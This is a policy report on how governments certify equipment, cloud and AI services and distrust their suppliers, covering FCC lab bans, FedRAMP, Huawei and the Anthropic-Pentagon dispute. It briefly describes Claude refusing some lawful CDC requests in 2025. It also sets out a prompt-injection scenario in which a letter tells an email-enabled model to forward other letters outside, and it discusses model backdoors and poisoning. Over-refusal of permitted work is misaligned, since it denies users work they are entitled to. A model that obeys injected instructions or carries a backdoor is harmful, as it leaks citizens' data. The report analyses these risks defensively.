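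A regulator could reasonably act without such evidence, because a laboratory that leaks designs to its government may leave no trace. But ownership is only a rough guide to the danger. The rule excludes honest laboratories with state shareholders, and it misses private ones that the Chinese government could pressure. The FCC recognised the second problem and asked in the same document whether it should bar every laboratory under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction.

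In October 2026 the FCC went further and voted unanimously to stop recognising laboratories in China, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*. The ban covers countries that deny reciprocal treatment to American laboratories and is due to take effect in December 2028, according to *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The report also gives Carr's figures for 2025, when laboratories in China tested 82% of devices and those in the United States about 4%.

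The new condition is that a country must accept American laboratories in return, which has little to do with whether its own laboratories are honest. An American-owned laboratory in Shenzhen would lose its recognition. So would laboratories in India and Ukraine, which the FCC listed in 2025 among the countries without a recognition agreement, unless their governments sign one or a comparable trade agreement. Carr defended the condition in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), arguing that such agreements give the FCC the powers it needs to oversee foreign laboratories. He pointed out that the FCC had required them until 2015.

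Carr also described plainly commercial aims. He hoped the change would bring testing back to the United States, and in an FCC announcement he praised President Trump for "putting reciprocity at the heart of our international commercial relations". *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts called the ban a "non-market" tactic that would raise costs. Costs will probably rise, at least at first, because laboratories elsewhere will have to take on four-fifths of the work. Security explains the 2025 ownership rule fairly well, but it explains much less of the 2026 ban.

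### The Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark, which the FCC adopted in March 2024, is a voluntary security label for internet-connected household devices. Shoppers can scan a code on the label to see details such as how long the maker promises to supply security updates. The FCC excluded companies owned by, controlled by, or affiliated with foreign adversaries. A baby monitor made by a Chinese state-owned company therefore cannot carry the label, however secure it is.

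The programme later faced a dispute over links between China and its lead administrator, the organisation chosen to coordinate it. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr’s Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC ‘Internet Of Things’ (IOT) Device* (2025), a critical blog post, blamed Carr for derailing the label. Some such links are more serious than others. A Chinese state shareholder might be able to influence an administrator's decisions. A branch in Shenzhen is weaker grounds for suspicion, because most devices for the American market are tested in China and any large testing company has good reason to work there.

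By late October 2026 the label had still not reached the shops on any device, including those from companies with no connection to China. Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who had taken charge, hoped to see labelled products within a year, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*. The FCC was also proposing that makers renew their certification every three years, and was considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and home security cameras, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Comments are due by 23 December.

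### Recognition between the EU and the United States

EU-US talks about recognising each other's cybersecurity assessments build on a general agreement the two sides signed in May 1998. Under it, certification bodies in Europe can approve radio devices for the American market, and either side can challenge the competence of the other's bodies. In May 2025, eight of the 39 bodies the FCC recognised were in EU countries. But these approvals concern radio rules, and none of the eight recognition agreements the FCC listed at the time dealt specifically with cybersecurity. For security evaluations, the United States and many EU countries still rely on the Common Criteria arrangement, with its 2014 limit.

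An agreement to recognize each other's labels on household devices would be difficult while no products carry the American one. Chinese manufacturers would also be a problem. If a European body approved a Chinese state company's camera and the United States accepted the result automatically, the camera could carry the American label even though FCC rules make its maker ineligible. The two sides would have to exclude such companies' products from recognition or agree on which manufacturers to distrust.

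## Approval for government purchase: FedRAMP

Agencies within one government can also accept each other's security reviews. Many American agencies buy the same cloud services (software or computing power that a company hosts in its data centres and provides over the internet). At first each agency vetted these services for itself. In 2011 the Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could share one review of each service. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the programme.

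### From application to approval

FedRAMP's traditional route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. Controls are safeguards such as keeping an inventory of equipment or scanning for known flaws. A company first determines its service's impact level (Low, Moderate or High) from the harm that would follow if the data leaked, changed or became unavailable. Each level has a list of required controls, called a baseline, and higher levels require more controls.

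Suppose a company wants FedRAMP approval for an online system that manages case files. It needs a sponsor, an agency that wants the system and is willing to review it. The company also hires an outside assessor, much as makers hire Common Criteria laboratories, to test the system's controls and write a report. If the agency accepts the remaining risk, it signs an "authority to operate", which lets its own staff use the system. FedRAMP then does a final review and lists the system as approved on its public Marketplace. A second agency can rely on the same documents but must sign its own authority to operate.

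In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its approvals "certifications" instead of "authorizations", according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). It also replaced the impact levels with classes: B for Low, C for Moderate, D for High, and a new entry class, A. The new name is more accurate, because each agency still decides whether to use a service. A company can even win a contract before it has FedRAMP's approval, as a Department of Veterans Affairs memo clarified (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

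A law of December 2022 wrote the programme into statute and required agencies to presume that an approved service's security assessment is adequate. Under the text in FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3613*, however, an agency remains responsible for the services it uses and can require more security if it shows a need. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that the 2011 policy relied on outside assessors by default, whereas the law makes FedRAMP itself responsible and only allows it to use them. The law lapses in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

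Approved companies must keep checking for flaws, a duty called continuous monitoring. Most Rev5 services scan once a month. In a July 2026 notice, FedRAMP (2026) called that insufficient and ordered every provider to adopt new rules by 7 December, with a grace period until March 2027. Under the new rules, providers prioritize flaws based on whether attackers can reach them from the internet and exploit them. FedRAMP also tests whether providers answer urgent messages. In July, 652 of 662 approved services answered. FedRAMP gave the other ten, which included products from Accenture and Forcepoint, two weeks to propose a remedy or lose their approval.

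### Speed, cost and the 20x redesign

In its review of the year, FedRAMP (2025) described its programme as "in crisis" in October 2024. It had approved little more than 350 services in 13 years, and nearly 90 more were waiting. Final approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new applicant could expect the whole process to take two or three years, if it could find a sponsor.

Approvals then sped up sharply. GSA approved 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), and FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists 144 for fiscal 2025. Final reviews now took under 30 days, about a twelfth of the earlier time. FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, but it had also changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, and now they checked whether agencies had enough information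 to judge the risk themselves. The shorter times therefore don't show how quickly FedRAMP could do the old review.

The programme's cost to companies is harder to establish. FedRAMP considered publishing the prices of cloud services and assessors on the Marketplace, but dropped the idea in February 2026 after many companies objected. In its own review, FedRAMP reported that the requirements had pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, which it considered worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

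The redesign, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. It drops the sponsor requirement for most services and replaces much of the written description with "Key Security Indicators", measurable results that software can check repeatedly. For example, a company might supply a program that checks every account for a second login step, rather than a paragraph about how staff log in. Such checks can keep up with a service that changes weekly. But the company writes them, so somebody else has to make sure they measure the right thing. In a review of the pilot for Moderate services, FedRAMP (2026) noted that assessors had been unsure how deeply to test.

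20x opened to all providers in the summer of 2026, and new Rev5 applications will end in June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Class A is the quickest way into the program. It accepts SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit, as a starting point for low-risk trials, and the company then has two years to arrange an assessment for a higher class. FedRAMP acknowledged concerns about the quality of these audits, but said Class A was meant to encourage companies to invest in a stricter certification before agencies used their services beyond low-risk trials. For the most sensitive services, FedRAMP (2026) planned a 20x pilot in late 2026 and a regular route in early 2027.

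### GCC High

In 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported how FedRAMP had approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive data. ProPublica drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, several of them anonymous.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product went to FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data travelled and where Microsoft encrypted it, starting with the email service. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted, and later sent diagrams that reviewers found incomplete. According to a former reviewer, two assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos,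 privately told FedRAMP that they could not get complete information either. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any information they would not put in a report for a paying client.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. That summer, Chinese hackers had broken into GCC, the cheaper version, which FedRAMP had approved. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with it at a meeting in December. A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team reviewed two of the product's many services, found basic problems with detecting and repairing flaws, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

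FedRAMP approved GCC High with conditions on 26 December 2024, although the cover report warned of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, that no standard for the diagrams existed, and that it had never received the team's final criticism. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' answers because it chooses which assessors are qualified. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said the programme had since strengthened its oversight. Rogers later joined Microsoft, which said her hiring was unrelated to the decision.

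Even if Microsoft is right about the diagrams, the summary is strong evidence that dependence influenced the decision. FedRAMP had the legal power to refuse. But its rules let agencies use the product during the review, so each year of delay made refusal more disruptive for the government and brought Microsoft more customers. Military contractors had adopted it too. FedRAMP could have let existing users stay while barring new agencies until the reviewers had their answers, which would at least have stopped the dependence from growing. Microsoft also had the Justice Department arguing for it, which a foreign newcomer with the same gaps in its documents would not have had.

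The programme is now less able to resist a large supplier. ProPublica reported that it had an annual budget of $10 million and about two dozen employees, or one for roughly every 28 approved services. Former staff called it a rubber stamp. Government policy on what the programme should do has also changed. A 2024 White House memorandum, OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, required an "expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies the information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to use that information, and in those cases nobody in government has properly checked the provider's claims.

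### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, although Pentagon rules barred foreigners from the department's most sensitive data. Microsoft had not told the department. The company called the arrangement "tightly monitored", but said after the report that it would stop using such engineers for Defense Department work. The Pentagon opened an investigation. Officials said the practice could have compromised national security, but that is not evidence that anyone stole data or planted a flaw.

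Microsoft had used the same arrangement in GCC High. The Justice Department prohibited non-citizens from maintaining its systems, and an employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of the engineers from the news. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention them, but said it had told Justice officials before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on any government system.

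A rule that excluded Chinese suppliers would not have caught this, because the supplier was American. To find out who could access the data, the government needed an accurate account of how Microsoft ran the service, but neither the assessors' reports nor FedRAMP's review had provided one.

### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 a council of federal technology chiefs asked FedRAMP to put AI chatbots at the front of the queue. The criteria published by FedRAMP (2025) have five parts. A service must:

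- offer business features such as central login and control over what each user can do;
- keep customers' data separate, and not let anything a model learns from the data leave without permission;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have the council's recommendation;
- be available through GSA's purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

These criteria concern the service around the model and do not require testing whether the model's answers are accurate or how easily an attacker can hijack it. The condition about demand also favours products that agencies already want, so agencies may again come to depend on them early. But AI companies did not have to spend years looking for a sponsor, and agencies got a common review before employees turned to unapproved tools.

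OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list. By November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot approval at Class C, Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B, and Anthropic had begun the process, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). The search company Perplexity had just received the first Class C approval under the full 20x rules.

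A separate agreement covers testing of the models themselves. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out models before their agencies decide what to buy, and in March 2026 CAISI agreed to help with evaluation there. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA and other agencies develop ways to measure a model's performance and security in their real work, before and after they adopt it. GSA says CAISI will also supply testing tools and help choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two bodies will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

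Neither announcement sets a pass mark or gives CAISI a veto, so an agency could buy a model that did badly on the tests. The agreement may still produce more useful tests than a national ranking does, because an agency that wants a model to sort benefit claims can test it on that task and will suffer the consequences if the test is misleading. CAISI has less at stake when it publishes comparisons with Chinese models. But it does both kinds of testing, and GSA's administrator presented the agreement as advancing "U.S. leadership in the global AI race". If the comparisons are slanted, the same choices of task and reference model could also shape the advice that buyers receive.

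### A Chinese model in an approved American cloud

Suppose an agency wants to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to sort and summarise letters from the public. It runs the model in an American company's FedRAMP-approved cloud. The agency might rent servers and install the model itself, or the cloud company might offer the model as part of its approved service.

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything in its service that is likely to handle federal data or affect the data's security. For resources that come from third parties, the provider must document how it uses them, why, and what it does to limit the danger. The rule does not mention AI models. Applied to this case, its general wording gives roughly the following:

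| Matter | Agency installs the model | Cloud company offers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the data centre, servers and storage | Approval covers it | Approval covers it |
| Software that runs the model and passes letters to it | Agency must assess it | Approval covers it |
| Reasons for using a Chinese model, and protections around it | Agency must consider them | Provider must document them if the model counts as a third-party resource |
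| Accuracy, resistance to hijacking, hidden behaviour | Approval does not cover them | Approval does not cover them |
| Whether the agency may use Chinese models at all | Other rules decide | Other rules decide |

In both cases the letters stay in the American cloud, which removes the main privacy problem with a Chinese company's own app.

But the data is safe only as long as the model cannot send it anywhere. If the agency lets the model answer letters by email, one letter could contain a hidden instruction to forward all the others to an outside address. A model that obeyed would be using access the agency gave it, so the letters would leave even though the encryption and login controls worked as the assessor found. Blocking email to unknown addresses would prevent this theft. To know how likely the model is to obey such an instruction, the agency would have to test that model with the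 access it intends to give it.

An approved American chatbot with the same access would need the same test. The Chinese model raises the further worry that its developer built in a backdoor, and FedRAMP's approval of the cloud provides no evidence for or against this.

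## Flaws in a product and distrust of its supplier: Huawei

A buyer who fears a backdoor has to think about the supplier as well as the product. Engineers can examine a product to find out whether it is badly made, but no laboratory test can show whether someone could compel its maker to harm customers, because that depends on laws, ownership and politics. The quality of a company's software doesn't show whether the company takes orders from a hostile government. Britain spent a decade examining equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of telephone network equipment, while also worrying about the Chinese government.

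### The evaluation centre

British officials had been managing the risks of Huawei's equipment since about 2004. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but everyone who worked there needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers.

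From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and the phone companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that the centre had 38 employees by the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. NCSC approved the centre's programme, and the centre sent its findings directly to the phone companies.

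Huawei paid for the examination, as makers do with Common Criteria laboratories. But it could not choose a more lenient laboratory, and it did not decide what the centre examined. Every year the board also had the accountants Ernst & Young check that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audit for 2018 had one minor finding, about the delivery of information and equipment. The centre's own reports were severe, which is stronger evidence that Huawei's funding did not make it lenient.

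### Binary equivalence

Programmers write software as source code, which a build process translates into a binary, the instructions that a machine runs. Huawei let the centre's staff search its source code for errors that an attacker could use, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If the company had shown the centre one version of the code and built its binaries from another, the staff would have reviewed code that the networks did not run.

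Inspectors can rule this out by checking for binary equivalence. They build the product themselves from the source code they have examined and compare the result with the binary that the maker ships. The two need not be identical, because a build can add harmless details such as the date, but the inspectors must be able to account for any differences. If they can, they know that the equipment runs the code they read, though not yet whether that code is any good.

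The centre could not do this for the equipment in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly. Some of the tools could produce different results from the same code, and Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Huawei achieved a repeatable build for one broadband product, but British phone companies could not install that version because their networks did not meet its technical requirements. NCSC and the centre concluded that redesigning the build process from scratch would be better than continuing to try to reproduce its results.

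Eight years after the centre opened, its staff therefore could not be sure that the code they read was the code in use. NCSC attributed this to disorganisation rather than deceit, but the same disorganisation would have helped anyone who wanted to hide something.

### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board still judged in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks. Its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered only limited assurance, and a year later the board reported that Huawei had made no material progress.

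One example from the 2019 report is a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei had promised better software, so the centre compared two major versions of the base station's software. The earlier one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. To fix one flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer might have had to find and replace every copy. The later version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

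The base station's software also broke Huawei's own rules about copying data in memory. Unsafe copying functions don't check that the data fits the space reserved for it, so an attacker may be able to send too much data and overwrite something important. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to the most common family of copying functions were unsafe. Some code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The oversight board suspected that developers were sometimes hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

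In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the phone companies. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering, but the NCSC saw no credible plan for spending the money.

NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Its view does not rule out backdoors, because a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a mistake. Even accidental defects put customers at risk, because anyone who knew about them, including Chinese spies, could have exploited them without Huawei's help.

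The findings show that Huawei fell well short of good practice. They cannot show that its software was worse than its competitors', because Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia, the main European suppliers, and published no comparable reports on them.

"Limited assurance" meant that NCSC understood the faults well enough to help phone companies work around them. NCSC could offer this only because the centre had spent years learning the equipment's weak points. In 2019, NCSC warned that this knowledge might not apply to new products, because Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another.

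### From a cap to a ban

In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as a "high-risk vendor". It barred the company from the core of 5G networks, which controls calls and data, and from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. Elsewhere it capped Huawei's share at 35%. NCSC's reasons were that the company's engineering was poor and that Chinese law could oblige it to act against Britain. NCSC thought these limits made the risk manageable.

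In May the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Foreign factories that used American tools or software, as nearly all advanced ones did, now needed an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Huawei would have to find other chips and redesign its products around them. NCSC reviewed the consequences and told ministers that it could no longer be confident of managing the security of Huawei's future 5G equipment.

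On 14 July the government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the restrictions since January would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

Between January and July, NCSC changed its view of products that Huawei had not yet designed. It had not discovered a backdoor, Chinese law had not changed, and the known engineering faults were no worse. Huawei said the ban was about American trade policy, not security. An American trade measure had indeed prompted the new assessment, but the technical concern was real, because a method that depends on knowing a supplier's products well is less reliable when the supplier has to replace their main components. That concern explains the ban on new purchases better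 than the order to remove equipment that NCSC already knew. Members of the governing party and the American government had been pressing for a complete ban since January, which probably helps explain the removal order.

The HCSEC Oversight Board kept reporting after the ban. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2020) appeared that September, later than usual, partly because of the work of analysing the American sanctions. It again offered only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Capacity Media reported that Huawei had by then promised binary equivalence for all network products sold in Britain from December 2020. That was the last month in which British companies could buy its 5G equipment. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted progress on binary equivalence but no overall improvement in engineering quality.

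### The American path

The United States moved towards excluding Huawei without a comparable public examination of its code. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published a report on Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese company. The committee had asked about their ownership, finances and links to the Communist Party, and found the answers evasive. It advised government agencies not to use the companies' equipment and urged private firms to choose other suppliers. It also considered British-style testing but judged it insufficient, because evaluators could not expect to find every weakness that a clever insider might plant in such complex products.

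Congress later turned this advice into law. A 2018 act barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and, from 2020, from signing contracts with companies that used it. In 2020 Congress told the FCC to publish a list, known as the Covered List, of equipment that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC adds products that Congress or a security agency has already judged dangerous and does not test them itself. In 2022 it stopped approving new telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE for sale.

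Removing the equipment already in use was expensive, even though the largest American phone companies had bought almost none of it. The main buyers were small, mostly rural companies, which had chosen it because it was cheap. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to compensate them, but the FCC calculated eligible costs of nearly $5 billion. Many companies waited years until Congress authorised the remaining roughly $3 billion in December 2024.

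The British board's 2019 findings only partly supported the concerns American officials had raised, though the law firm Skadden (2019) judged that the findings bolstered those concerns. American officials mainly feared that the Chinese government would use Huawei, whereas the board found bad engineering and did not blame the Chinese state for it.

### Excluding a supplier whatever tests show

The first argument for excluding a supplier such as Huawei is that its government could force it to help with spying. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company would have little chance of fighting a secret order in an independent court. Huawei denied that the law could force it to plant backdoors and said it would refuse to do so. Customers cannot rely on that promise, since a company under a secret order would have to say the same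 thing. A better objection to excluding Huawei is that other states have similar powers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described the agency intercepting American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance tools. A Chinese ministry could use the same argument to exclude American suppliers.

The buyer must also have reason to think the supplier's government would use its power against them. Chinese hacking campaigns against Western networks are good evidence of hostile intent but weaker evidence that China would use Huawei, because the discovery of a planted backdoor would ruin the company's business abroad, and the hackers have found other ways in. But in a war, the Chinese government might care more about disabling an enemy's phone network than about Huawei's sales. So the danger is a small chance of very great harm, and years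 without an incident do little to disprove it.

Network suppliers could usually carry out a hostile order, because they send software updates and often maintain the equipment. Phone companies can make this harder by controlling who may connect to sensitive equipment and monitoring what that equipment does. NCSC considered such measures essential, but they fail if the supplier also provides the monitoring systems, which is one reason to keep the supplier out of the network's core.

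Another premise of the argument is that testing cannot remove the danger. Inspectors can miss a hidden flaw, and an update can introduce one after they have finished. They also cannot find an order that a government has not yet given. Examining and rebuilding every update would make an attack harder, but Britain could not do this reliably even for products in use. The premise is strong, but it applies to every supplier. A buyer who relied on it alone would have to stop buying network equipment, so the case against a particular supplier has to rest on the evidence of compulsion and hostile intent.

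The security gained by excluding a supplier must also outweigh the expense and any new risks. Without Huawei, most Western phone companies depend on Ericsson and Nokia, so a serious flaw in either company's equipment could affect more networks. The cost of replacing equipment is easiest to justify where an attack would do the most harm. This favours something like the British limits of January 2020 over a complete ban, unless the buyer thinks attackers could reach the core through equipment at the edge of the network.

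If all these claims hold, a government can reasonably exclude a supplier whose products have no known flaws. But it should then present evidence about the supplier, because reports of bad code do not show whether anyone could compel the company. For the same reason, the supplier cannot remove the distrust by writing better software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, although it is an American company. Its Claude models had passed demanding checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA had approved Claude under FedRAMP at the High level. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers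 also tested each new model before using it.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not consider Claude safe for those uses. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

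The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the model might contain backdoors. The government later backed away from this, because Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version, and that models were too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate, as Fortune (2026) reported.

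Parts of the argument against Huawei also apply to Anthropic. A company that trains a model can influence what the next version will refuse to do, and hidden behaviour in a model is at least as hard to find as a flaw in source code. But this is true of every AI company, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Huawei differed because a foreign government might give it secret orders, and the Pentagon alleged nothing of the kind about Anthropic. It pointed instead to the company's statements in the press, its insistence on the two restrictions, and a question one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in an operation.

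The Pentagon had a more modest worry, that Claude might refuse a request during a battle even if nobody intended it to. Such a refusal could be disastrous. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's wider order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised that order.

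Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about them. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a supplier does not become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered milder measures, though the law required it to.

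The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product's design, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges in Washington suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation under this law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

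The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in military work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. It also weakens the need for evidence about a supplier, because a company's open objections to some uses of its product can now support a fear that it will secretly tamper with that product. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases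 since 2018.

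## When a security rule protects home industry

A government that may exclude a supplier without finding a flaw in its product can use the same power to help the supplier's competitors. Disguised protection is a rule that officials justify by security but whose main aim or effect is to favour home producers. The aim is hard to prove, because ministers rarely admit to it and often have several aims at once. The effect proves little by itself, since any rule that keeps out foreign products helps the companies that remain. Four questions give better evidence:

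1. Does the rule concern the product, or its origin?
2. Must home products meet it too?
3. Would a milder rule give the same security?
4. Who gains?

A bad answer to one of the four questions does not prove that a security rule is protectionist. The case for excluding Huawei was serious even though it rested on the company's origin. But a rule that does badly on all four questions needs a very good explanation.

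### What trade law requires

Most trading countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade treaties and sets up panels to judge disputes. The first three questions resemble duties in its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, which covers compulsory product requirements and the procedures for checking that products meet them. Members must treat imports no less favourably than similar home products. A requirement may serve national security, but it must not restrict trade more than necessary, given the risks of not having it.

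The agreement also regulates the tests. Foreign makers have the same right to an assessment as domestic makers, and officials must not make them wait longer. Testers may ask only for the information they need, must keep it confidential, and may be no stricter than necessary for "adequate confidence" in the product. A government can therefore demand a product's source code only if its laboratories need the code to reach that confidence.

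The agreement does not cover specifications that governments write for their own purchases. Those fall under a separate procurement agreement, which binds only the countries that have joined it. China and India had not joined when they made the rules described below.

### The security exception

A country can also invoke Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on goods. Article XXI permits action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. Two concern nuclear materials and military supplies. Most cybersecurity rules would have to rely on the third, "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The treaty on services has a nearly identical clause.

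American negotiators drafted the security exception in 1947. One of them warned that if it were too broad, "under the guise of security, countries will put on measures" with a commercial purpose, according to the record in Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), *International Trade Law Through the Cases*. No panel interpreted the exception until 2019, when one ruled on Ukraine's 2016 complaint about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia argued that each country judges its own security and that the panel had no power to review the matter. The United States, though not a party to the dispute, also argued that panels could not review such claims.

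The panel disagreed and divided the exception into parts. A panel decides whether a war or emergency existed and whether the country acted during it. Armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis" both count. The country may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the emergency is from war. The measure must also be plausibly connected to those interests. If it is, the country alone decides whether the measure was necessary.

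Russia won under this test because the United Nations General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and the restrictions concerned the border with Ukraine. In *Separating the Political from the Economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen found obvious economic motives for the same restrictions, which made them doubt both Russia's good faith and the plausibility of its defence. The panel's test allowed a measure with both security and economic motives to pass, but a government can still fail it. In 2020 a second panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari sports channel.

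The American steel case was a clearer defeat for a government. In 2018 the United States placed extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. It told the panel that a worldwide glut of steel was an emergency in international relations. As Johnson explains in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the panel accepted that a country has broad discretion over what is necessary, but required one of the listed situations to actually exist. In its December 2022 report on China's complaint, the panel concluded that none did (WTO, 2022). Norway, Switzerland and Turkey won parallel cases.

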